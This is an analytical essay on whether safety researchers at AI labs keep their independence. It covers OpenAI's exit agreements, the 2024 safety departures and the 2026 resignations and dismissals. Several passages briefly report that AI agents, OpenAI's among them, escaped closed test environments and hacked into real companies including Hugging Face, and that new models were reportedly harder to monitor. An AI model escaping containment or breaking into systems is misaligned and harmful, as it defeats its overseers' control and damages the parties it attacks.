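A safety researcher could have agreed with all of this for reasons unrelated to her shares. The board had explained very little, and if OpenAI collapsed, much of its staff would probably go to Microsoft, where no non-profit board would oversee them. She would also have seen nearly everyone around her signing. Her financial interest, her colleagues' example and some decent arguments all gave her reasons to sign, so we can't tell from the letter which of them moved her. But the letter's last complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea of a safety team that resists its employer. OpenAI's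 charter put its duty to humanity first, and people who feared AI enough might have thought the board had a point.

### The price of criticising OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign an exit agreement five months later is a clearer test, because his financial interests conflicted with his convictions. He had already shown concern about AI in detailed forecasts he published before joining OpenAI in 2022. He resigned in April 2024 and later described a wider exodus of safety staff.

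OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, as the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* in May 2024. Company documents that Piper obtained gave OpenAI the power to reduce a former employee's vested holding to nothing, or to exclude them from tender offers. Shares are worth little if their owner can't sell them, so the second power was nearly as strong as the first.

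Kokotajlo would not sign. He estimated that the equity he was giving up was at least 85% of his family's net worth, and the *New York Times* valued it at about $1.7 million. This is very strong evidence of his own independence, but much weaker evidence of his colleagues', since others did sign and the secrecy clause kept outsiders from knowing who. It was therefore a serious mistake to take former staff's silence before May 2024 as a sign that they had no complaints.

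After Piper's first report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published documents bearing his signature that gave the company that power. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released people from earlier promises not to criticize the company, unless the promises were mutual. In June it agreed to let former staff sell equity in tender offers on the same terms as current staff. In July Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had banned criticism, and said that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns.

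The changes removed the most direct penalty for speaking out, but former staff are still bound by confidentiality, and anyone who resigns still loses their unvested shares. A stock market listing should weaken the company's hold further, because the company can no longer choose who gets to sell. Anthropic's staff will reach that point when their lock-up ends, while OpenAI's must wait for a listing that the company has already postponed.

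## What do the 2024 departures from OpenAI show?

Daniel Kokotajlo was one of many safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024. Several of them had worried about AI long before the company hired them, and some publicly explained why they were leaving. Their departures are good evidence that mission-driven researchers can resist an employer. They are much less reassuring about the safety staff who remained, because the company had fewer independent researchers after each one left.

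### The team and the promise

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and admitted that it did not yet have a way to control such a system. It gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems. It planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up that system's work. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years.

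The promise covered a fixed amount rather than a share of whatever the company bought later, so it was less generous than it sounds. Suppose OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023 and 800,000 three years later. A fifth of the original chips would be 20,000, or 2.5% of the later total.

In the announcement, OpenAI also invited machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment to "make the switch". Other members came from OpenAI's earlier alignment team or from elsewhere in the company. So some members of a team meant to prevent a catastrophe may not have particularly feared AI before they joined.

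### Two dismissals

In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner was on the Superalignment team, and Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. Little is public about Izmailov's case, but Aschenbrenner gave his side in a June interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

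Aschenbrenner had a clear prior record of concern about AI safety. Goldman (2025) reports in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* that Aschenbrenner co-founded Columbia University's effective altruism group, wrote essays that circulated among AI safety researchers and worked for a charitable fund with close ties to effective altruism.

Leopold Aschenbrenner said that while at OpenAI he wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to some board members, and human resources gave him a formal warning. In the spring of 2024 a lawyer asked him about his views on AGI, whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had done during the board's attempt to remove Sam Altman. He was one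 of the few employees who had not signed the letter calling for Altman's return. The company then dismissed him.

The alleged leak was a safety planning document that he had shared with three outside researchers months earlier. He said that such sharing was normal at the time and that he had removed anything sensitive. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* notes that OpenAI had already published its aim of solving alignment in four years.

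OpenAI rejects his account. A spokesperson said the security concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation" and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims. Aschenbrenner admits he could have been more diplomatic, and an OpenAI researcher told Goldman that Aschenbrenner was never afraid to annoy his superiors, "to a degree I found alarming". His managers may have disliked his bluntness as much as what he said.

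Both sides agree, however, that he took a safety concern to the board, which is what defenders hope committed staff will do. Colleagues who saw him lose his job some months later could easily have concluded that raising such concerns was dangerous, whatever the company's real reason.

He resisted pressure from OpenAI and turned down nearly $1 million of its equity because he would not sign the exit agreement. But within two months of leaving, he had published a long essay on how soon AGI might arrive and launched a hedge fund that invests in companies likely to profit from AI. By October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. A former OpenAI governance researcher said that some people who fear AI could cause human extinction now think he "sold out", while a friend at Anthropic saw the fund as a way to be taken seriously in finance. His case shows that someone can be independent of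 an employer and still acquire a large financial interest in the industry's growth.

### May 2024

Sutskever announced on 14 May that he was leaving OpenAI. He called the company's progress "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident that it would build safe and beneficial AGI. Hetzner (2024) took this to suggest that safety was not his reason for leaving.

Two years later, RTÉ reported, Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for OpenAI's directors that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying". He was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). Sutskever may have changed his mind about Altman before he left, since he had publicly regretted his part in Altman's dismissal. But his farewell message praised Altman and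 gave no sign that he had built a case against him, so such messages are poor evidence of why people leave.

Leike resigned the same week and was much blunter. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, quote his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities. He also said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He wanted the company to put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models. He asked his colleagues to change the company's culture and told them he was counting on them, but he didn't urge them to leave.

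OpenAI then dissolved the Superalignment team and told its remaining members, about 25 people, that it would move them to other jobs in the company.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, all of whom said the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could request more in between. The sources said senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

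OpenAI could have defended itself by pointing to the wording. One source said the company never told the team whether it meant 20% in each year, 5% a year, or a little at first and most of it in the fourth year. OpenAI also said in the announcement that it expected other teams to contribute to the work, so some of the computing power might have gone to them. But if the company meant to deliver most of it later, it was odd to refuse modest requests in the meantime, and after ten months the team no longer existed. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

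Complaints from people close to this team deserve some caution, because most research teams probably want more chips than they get. But OpenAI had made a public promise, and six people agreed that it had fallen far short. Aschenbrenner also told Patel that the promise had attracted many of the team's recruits and that OpenAI had decided not to keep it.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that they were grateful for his work and that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They described an approach that emphasized testing models under development more than theories about how to make future ones safe. They may sincerely have thought this approach was better, but it was also easier to fit around a series of product launches.

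### The letter and the later exits

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024), published on 4 June, called on frontier labs to make four commitments. The labs would stop banning or punishing criticism about risks, and would give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They would also support open criticism as long as it protected trade secrets, and would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other routes had failed.

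Thirteen people signed the letter, 11 of them current or former OpenAI staff. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, as did two of the seven who had left. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person who signed by name while working at a frontier lab. So there was dissent inside OpenAI, but nobody there was willing to sign this letter by name, which left the public little to judge.

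William Saunders, one of the named signers, had worked on the Superalignment team and resigned in February. Although he was not content, he answered "no comment" when somebody asked him at the time why he had quit.

Resignations continued over the summer. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of the roughly 30 staff who had worked on AGI safety were left by August. Those who had recently left included Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jeffrey Wu and the co-founder John Schulman. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," Kokotajlo said. He thought the company was marginalising people who focused on AGI safety, and that its communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what researchers could publish.

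His figure is an estimate by a critic who had left in April, and it depends on whom he counted as working on AGI safety. He also said he couldn't speak to everybody's reasons for leaving. But the figure is plausible given how many people had publicly left, and OpenAI did not offer a different number in its reply. A spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

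In October, Miles Brundage resigned after more than six years. He had led OpenAI's policy research and then its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for more powerful AI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he gave independence as one of his main reasons. "I want to be less biased," he wrote. He found it difficult to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day, and he was sure his analysis had contained some bias despite his efforts.

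His other reasons were that OpenAI's limits on publishing had become too much for him and that he had already given its leaders most of the advice he had. He couldn't say which reason mattered most. He accepted that companies need some limits on publishing, and had helped write OpenAI's. But he wanted to work on subjects that he couldn't easily publish on from inside the company, and he thought people often dismissed warnings from industry as hype.

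Brundage's admission is unusually good evidence about capture because he had strong convictions and no obvious reason to exaggerate his own bias. About 12 years earlier, he had decided to devote his life to roughly the goal that OpenAI later adopted, making sure that AGI benefits everyone. He was still not confident that he could judge the company fairly, though his commitment may have helped him notice the problem. He left more as a precaution against bias than as a protest. He said that no frontier lab was ready for AGI, but he still advised many people to work at OpenAI, especially on safety and security.

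Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, suggests a less idealistic reason for Brundage's departure. OpenAI had gradually narrowed his job by hiring senior people to take over parts of it, and his economics researchers were about to move to its new chief economist. Altman had also commented on a draft of Brundage's farewell post, which may have softened it. OpenAI said it was excited to follow his independent work and offered him money, computing credits and early access to models. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because he thought the help might compromise his independence or make people doubt it.

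The company divided the rest of his team among other groups. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the team, also left. She testified in May 2026 that members had the chance to find other jobs at OpenAI but that she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, Piedmont Exedra reported.

### Were the most worried staff more likely to leave?

If conviction protects people from capture, one might expect staff with a prior record of concern about AI to have left OpenAI at a higher rate than their colleagues. Some of the best-known people who left had such a record. Kokotajlo had published forecasts about AI, Aschenbrenner and Brundage had chosen their careers partly because of AI, and Leike had researched alignment at Google DeepMind before he joined OpenAI.

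Sutskever and Schulman fit the pattern less well. Both helped found OpenAI and were best known for making AI more capable. Sutskever made alignment his main research focus only in 2023, according to the company's announcement of the Superalignment team. Meyer reports that both men left to concentrate more on safe AI. Some people seem to become more worried while working at a lab, and a researcher apparently doesn't need to come from the AI risk community to leave over safety.

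The researcher Suchir Balaji resigned in August 2024, after nearly four years at OpenAI, because he had concluded that the company was breaking copyright law and that chatbots did more harm than good. He did not leave over catastrophic risk either.

These cases can't show whether worried people left at a higher rate, because journalists mostly wrote about leavers who were senior or willing to talk. Nobody seems to have compiled what the other leavers, or the people who stayed, believed before OpenAI hired them. If, for example, 10 of the 14 people who left had a prior record of concern, and so did 11 of the 16 who stayed, the proportions would be 71% and 69%, and prior concern would have made almost no difference to who left.

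### Other reasons for leaving

A lab can lose safety researchers because rivals recruit them. Leike and Schulman both moved to Anthropic, and Sutskever started his own company. Safety researchers often move between labs, as the METR recruiter's list suggested. A researcher might leave for a better job, with more chips and friendlier managers, without having any serious disagreement with the lab.

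In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, Salib (2024) argues that the safety researchers resigned because they thought OpenAI had stopped supporting their work. At the time, OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to study dangerous AI, because it had the leading models and vast resources. He says people who sincerely feared AI would not have given that up otherwise. He also considers whether safety research had become unnecessary and its leaders were merely trying to stay relevant. He finds this implausible, because Leike and Sutskever could easily have switched to well-paid work on making models more powerful.

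This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the leavers were protecting their careers. It is a weaker reply to anyone who thinks they left for better offers, since Leike could continue much the same work at Anthropic. His exit shows that he preferred one frontier lab to another, and moving between labs is a smaller sacrifice than leaving the field. Kokotajlo's exit is much harder to explain by a better offer, because he was prepared to give up his equity so that he could criticise the company, as VentureBeat reported.

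The failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023 probably also contributed. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems with computing power got worse afterwards. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work, and the sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to secure its share. On this account, the team suffered partly because its leader had lost a fight for control of the company. A sixth source disagreed and said the shortage had existed from the start. Kokotajlo told Goldman that his concerns also predated the board crisis, though the removal of safety-focused board members "sort of sealed the deal".

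The fight for control and the disagreement about safety are hard to separate, because people who didn't trust Altman could hardly trust his promises about safety. But one former employee later wrote that the untrustworthiness of OpenAI's leaders was a significant reason for leaving, while bad safety policies were not. An outsider would have been wrong to count that resignation as a protest against unsafe models.

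Altman and Brockman also disagreed with Leike about research. They wanted close, repeated testing of models under development, while he wanted much more preparation for systems that did not yet exist. A manager could reasonably have thought that work on current models would teach researchers more. Salib replies that OpenAI had recently warned of extinction and was reckless to disband the team responsible for that risk after ten months, however much the company had learned. He is probably right that such a fast reversal needed a better explanation than OpenAI gave. But he goes too far in saying that either the company had stopped taking safety seriously or the departing staff were delusional. OpenAI's leaders could have taken the danger seriously but misjudged it, or let commercial pressure persuade them that a cheaper approach was wiser.

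The researchers who left gave different reasons. Leike described a dispute over priorities and resources, Kokotajlo described a loss of trust, and Brundage said he mostly wanted independence and freedom to publish. OpenAI also lost other senior people that year, including its chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Comparing how many researchers left its safety teams and its other teams in 2024 would help show how much of the loss was specific to safety.

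### Who was left

The departing staff who publicly criticised OpenAI had clearly kept some independence. Leike criticised the company after serving as an executive there, and Kokotajlo and Saunders later accused it of opposing a Californian AI safety bill with arguments that "do not seem in good faith". Most of the public criticism came after people had resigned, when their jobs no longer depended on silence, but Aschenbrenner had objected from inside, and Leike says he had been disagreeing with the leadership for quite some time. Leike also hadn't signed the staff letter for Altman's return, though he had publicly called on the board to resign.

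The researchers' independence did little to restrain OpenAI in the disputes that mattered most to them. The Superalignment team had a public promise of computing power, a co-founder among its leaders and members willing to resign, yet it still didn't get the computing power. OpenAI's change to its exit agreements was a clear concession, but it followed press reports. The team may have prevented worse decisions that outsiders never heard about, but outsiders can judge the dispute over computing power against OpenAI's own commitment, which it did not meet.

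The departures may also have left OpenAI with a more accommodating safety staff. Suppose that 20 of Kokotajlo's original 30 were strong dissenters, and that 12 of them left along with 2 others. Dissenters would then make up 8 of the remaining 16, so their share would fall from 67% to 50% and they would lose their majority.

The starting numbers are invented, and the result depends on who leaves. If rival labs had hired away 7 dissenters and 7 others, 13 of the remaining 16 would be dissenters, and their share would have risen to 81%. Kokotajlo's figures are consistent with either case. Selective exit makes a team more accommodating only if dissenters leave at a higher rate than their colleagues, as in the first case, where 60% of the dissenters and 20% of the others leave. Leike's and Kokotajlo's statements make that case seem more likely, but we can't tell from them how large the difference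 was.

Even if the dissenters' share of the smaller team rose, there would be fewer of them, so the team would be less likely to produce a whistleblower. If each dissenter independently had a 10% chance of reporting serious wrongdoing, a team with 20 dissenters would have an 88% chance of producing at least one report. The chance would be 75% with 13 dissenters and 57% with 8.

New recruits could make up for the loss or add to it. If OpenAI replaced all 14 people who left in the first example, and 4 of the recruits were strong dissenters, the team would be back to 30 people, but only 12 (40%) would be strong dissenters. The people most worried about AI may have been the least likely to apply, because they could read Leike's statement before deciding where to work.

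Some of the dissenters who left OpenAI joined Anthropic and strengthened its safety teams. The world may be safer if worried researchers work where managers listen to them. But people tend to move to labs they trust, so a researcher who dissented at OpenAI may be less likely to dissent at Anthropic.

### Why staying is not capture

The 16 or so who stayed had not necessarily been captured. In the first example, half of them are still strong dissenters. At least four people who worked at OpenAI in June 2024 were unhappy enough to sign the letter on the right to warn, though the letter doesn't show whether they were safety staff.

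Some people had practical reasons to stay. Kokotajlo had friends who kept working on AGI safety at OpenAI, and he said some former members of the Superalignment team had moved to groups where they could do similar research. Others may have feared that someone less careful would replace them, needed the salary, or agreed with Altman and Brockman that testing current models was the best way to learn.

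Joshua Achiam stayed at OpenAI and in September 2024 took charge of a new Mission Alignment team, which the company later disbanded, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Brundage worked with him to hand over some projects. The fact that Brundage left while Achiam carried on with part of the work seems a poor reason to consider Brundage independent and Achiam captured.

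People can also disagree with their employer for a long time before they leave. Kokotajlo said that he started considering resigning before the board crisis of November 2023 and regretted waiting until the following April. He, Leike and Saunders were all still at OpenAI in January 2024, so being employed there that month did not show that a safety researcher was content with the company.

Kokotajlo warned those who remained about groupthink. He said that majority opinion and incentives shape which views seem reasonable inside a company, so it is unsurprising when a lab concludes that humanity would benefit if it won the race to AGI. His warning is a good reason to examine the judgements of those who stayed closely, but staying doesn't show which of them had adopted that conclusion. What they said and did while they still had something to lose would be better evidence.

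## Do safety staff criticise their employers in public today?

In June 2024, four current OpenAI employees signed the "right to warn" letter, all anonymously. Two years later, senior safety staff at Anthropic were writing under their own names that AI might kill everyone. Staff have clearly become more willing to speak, but most of what they say in public is about the whole industry, and their employers often say it too. Criticism of a particular lab's actions is still rare and comes mostly from people who have left.

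### September 2026

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years on pretraining, making models more capable, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and was not on a safety team. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company had no business starting. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models, and he urged researchers at other labs to call for different conditions.

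Coxon gave up Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because staff have to stay six months before any vest, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still owns shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as harshly, so his posts are hard to explain as an attempt to promote either company. He accused Anthropic of taking part in a reckless race rather than of any particular lapse, and told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would force it to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models.

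The two safety leads who publicly backed Coxon endorsed only part of his criticism. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. But he believed the company was trying its best, which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge that it was acting irresponsibly. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure the labs were under, but never called it fake.

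Samuel Marks, another safety lead at Anthropic, said he was posting in a personal capacity. According to Nolan, he wrote that companies keep building AI systems because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He added that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards ...". He also mentioned that models "from multiple developers" had recently hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies. Anthropic was one of those developers, but he did not name it in that phrase.

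### What a statement costs the employer

A public statement is good evidence of independence only if a captured researcher would be unlikely to make it. One way to judge this is to ask what the statement costs the employer. From cheapest to most expensive, lab staff can make roughly four kinds:

- General warnings, such as that AI could cause human extinction or that the industry is moving too fast.
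- Support for regulation, such as a law that would let governments slow AI development.
- Criticism of a named company decision, such as the release of a particular model after too little testing.
- Disclosure of internal facts, such as a failed test that the company had kept quiet about.

A general warning applies to every lab, so it gives customers no reason to switch. Regulation usually applies to competitors too, and a large company may find it easier to comply with than a small one. Criticism of a lab's decision gives customers, investors and regulators a reason to object to that company in particular. Disclosure also gives them facts they can check and perhaps use in court.

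Which public statements cause an employer the most trouble can depend on the circumstances. When OpenAI opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024, an employee who campaigned for the bill would probably have caused the company more trouble than one who complained about an old product launch.

What the employer is already saying also matters. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Shortly before Coxon resigned, Anthropic said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", as Huamani (2026) reports in *'Gambling with our lives'*. Only days earlier, OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, had said that AI was entering a frightening phase that would be hard to control. An Anthropic researcher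 who warns of extinction is therefore agreeing with her employer. She may be completely sincere, but a colleague who had just as sincerely come to share all the company's views would post much the same thing.

Suppose half of a lab's safety staff are independent and half are captured, and that 60% of the independent half and 40% of the captured half would publicly warn about extinction. A reader of such a warning should raise their estimate of the chance that its author is independent from 50% to only 60%. Suppose also that 10% of the independent staff and 1% of the captured staff would publicly criticise a named decision. A reader of one of those criticisms should raise the estimate from 50% to 91%.

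On the same made-up numbers, a researcher who never criticises a named decision still has a 48% chance of being independent, because nine in ten independent researchers keep quiet too. Silence is therefore very poor evidence that a researcher has been captured, even though public criticism is good evidence that they have resisted capture.

Most of what Hubinger and Marks wrote belongs with the general warnings. The exception is Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan, since it concerns his own employer and field, and few press officers would have chosen to publish it weeks before a share offering. Still, the remark fits Anthropic's argument that the world needs a way to pause, and he softened it by praising the company's efforts. A call for Anthropic to stop training stronger models until it had a plan would have been a much clearer sign of independence.

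Coxon also wrote in his thread that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. If he is right, the labs' leaders have been understating their worries, whereas people who call the warnings marketing would expect them to exaggerate. But he named nobody, so outsiders can't check his claim.

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, had left Anthropic seven months earlier. His warning of a "world in peril" spread and made the headline of Good Morning America's *Expert at AI company resigns with warning of 'world in peril'* (2026). Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) mentions that he left partly to write poetry, which makes it unlikely that he was seeking a better job at another lab. But a warning about the state of the world does Anthropic very little harm, since it doesn't specify what the company should have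 done differently.

### A letter the bosses liked

In July 2026, employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling for the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios counted more than 1,200 signatories, and by September there were over 1,300. Some went further in statements of their own. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said people had to coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

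The letter is weak evidence of independence, though. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, and that he had discussed the need for a slowdown with White House officials. The signatories also accepted that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from slowing down alone, which is the reason the labs give for carrying on. An OpenAI employee who signed was therefore asking the government for something her chief executive also wanted, and excusing the company for not slowing down on its own in the meantime.

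The signatures may still be evidence of staff independence. Altman's support came during a bad month for OpenAI, which revealed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped from a closed testing environment and hacked into other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff pressure may have helped to move executives toward a slowdown, in which case the letter and the company agree partly because staff changed the executives' minds. We can't tell who persuaded whom from the final agreement alone, but drafts of the letter, or messages from before executives got involved, would help to show this.

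Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of the signatories by company or job. Olson estimates that four of the labs have about 373 safety staff. Even if all of them had signed, they would make up only about 29% of the 1,300 signatories. Meta's safety staff would add some, but most signatories probably had other jobs.

This slightly weakens the case made by defenders of safety teams, who argue that safety staff are unusual because of where they came from. If hundreds of engineers who build the models will sign the same letter, signing it doesn't show that safety staff are different. But some of those engineers may also have come from the AI risk community, like the Princeton group's imaginary student.

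### Criticism of the company itself

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, writing that the company's culture was broken. He had led transparency work on its safety team and been responsible for the safety reports that accompanied 12 of its launches, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

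Robinson mainly criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's name for releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this method guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. He wanted labs to operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) also reports his remark that he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aeroplanes fly safely or running reactors without a meltdown.

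Robinson was attacking the way OpenAI releases its products, so the company could not agree with his essay as easily as it agreed with the July letter. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. The essay is therefore better evidence of independence than any warning about extinction. But Robinson criticised a method and a culture, and in the passages that the press quoted, he did not name any of the 12 launches as a mistake, although few people were in a better position to do so.

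Robinson also described how constant work can wear down a company's critics, even if no one persuades or threatens them. He wrote that perhaps he should have stayed and fought for changes, but that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had the chance to consider big changes, let alone make them. A researcher can keep her convictions through years of this and still change nothing, because she spends every week finishing the report for the next launch. Robinson concluded that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the company.

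It is unclear whether he came from the AI risk community, because reports of his resignation describe his work at OpenAI but not his earlier career. His essay expresses fear of artificial minds that could be smarter than people and might not do what people want, which is the community's central worry. But he takes his remedies from aviation and nuclear power, and he complains that OpenAI employs too few people from such industries. If he came from outside the community, he would be another critic with no early record of fearing AI, like Suchir Balaji in 2024. His job might explain his criticism better than his background does, because he had to write down what could go wrong with one launch after another.

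Robinson and Coxon both spoke after they had resigned. The best example of someone criticising an employer while still working there is a post by Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI. In September 2026 he wrote that he was glad the company let him admit to being "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) recounts. OpenAI fired him within three weeks. The post did the company little damage because he didn't say what he was unhappy about, but it is still hard to imagine a captured employee writing it.

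### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff. Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026) relays the allegation that they shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In its first statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), OpenAI accused them of handling sensitive information outside company procedures and "breaking the trust essential to our work".

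Besides Korbak, the company had dismissed Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) describes their roles in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the non-profit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and each gave a separate account on X:

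- Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and IT had not acted on her request to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.
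- Balesni had been working across the company on keeping advanced models easy for people to monitor. According to the letter, he had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

They also denied having told The Information that OpenAI's newest models were becoming harder to monitor, which it had reported on 1 September.

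OpenAI disputed their version. It said an investigation had found a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). An internal memo praised the three for their contributions to safety. When TechCrunch asked which policies they had broken, the company did not answer directly. Bot Mutiny knew of no outside review that had tested either account when it published *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) on 11 October.

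The timing looks bad for OpenAI, which fired all three within weeks of their September posts about safety concerns or the need to slow down. Yet more than a thousand lab employees had signed a letter with a similar message, with Altman's approval, so a call for slower development is unlikely to explain the dismissals by itself. Unlike most of those employees, Korbak and Balesni handled sensitive facts and dealt with outsiders. That could explain their dismissals in two ways. People in that position have more chances to mishandle information, and they are also the people a company would most want to remove if it disliked what outsiders were learning.

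The three cases may also have different explanations. An employer can reasonably object to someone reading an executive's email, even by accident, and that has no obvious connection to how Korbak spoke to METR. Labs also have good safety reasons to guard some secrets, as Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo on OpenAI's weak security illustrates.

OpenAI could help settle the matter by publishing the rules it says the three broke and the dates it adopted them. The researchers say that internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". If a rule came after the conduct, OpenAI's case would be very weak. It would also help to know how the company treated staff who shared similar material for commercial reasons. If it only warned them, the safety researchers would have good grounds for complaint.

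The dismissals can discourage other staff even if they were justified, because colleagues have to guess at the reason. Suppose a safety researcher has $2 million of unvested shares and thinks she has a 1% chance of losing her job if she talks frankly to an outside evaluator. Her expected loss in shares is $20,000. If the dismissals raise her estimate to 6%, her expected loss rises to $120,000, and she may decide to let someone else answer the evaluator's questions. Wang told those still at OpenAI that they could be next "without being told why". The three also feared that the company would use their dismissal as a reason to end METR's work or narrow its access.

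Korbak's work with METR may have hurt OpenAI more than anything he posted. In late August, METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face attack, which gave outsiders facts about the company that general warnings don't contain. OpenAI had invited METR in, so the company had chosen to allow this disclosure. But an outside investigation depends on employees who will explain what the records mean, and a captured employee could easily have been less helpful without breaking any rule.

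In the letter of 8 October, former OpenAI staff criticised a specific decision, the dismissals, and disclosed a little about how the company ran its investigation. They had already lost their jobs when they published it. Their requests were much milder than their accusations. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, to preserve its ability to monitor its models and to support open discussion with outside researchers. OpenAI said it agreed.

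### What labs allow their staff to say

A researcher's contract can push her toward statements that carry little risk. Under his agreement with Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith can warn about extinction whenever he likes, and presumably call for regulation, but he needs the company's approval to write about his work there.

Those are fairly generous terms for a large company, and Carlsmith was already a well-known writer when he agreed to them. A less prominent recruit may have to accept stricter terms. If most safety staff work under similar rules, outsiders should expect many general warnings from them and few specific complaints, whatever the staff privately think.

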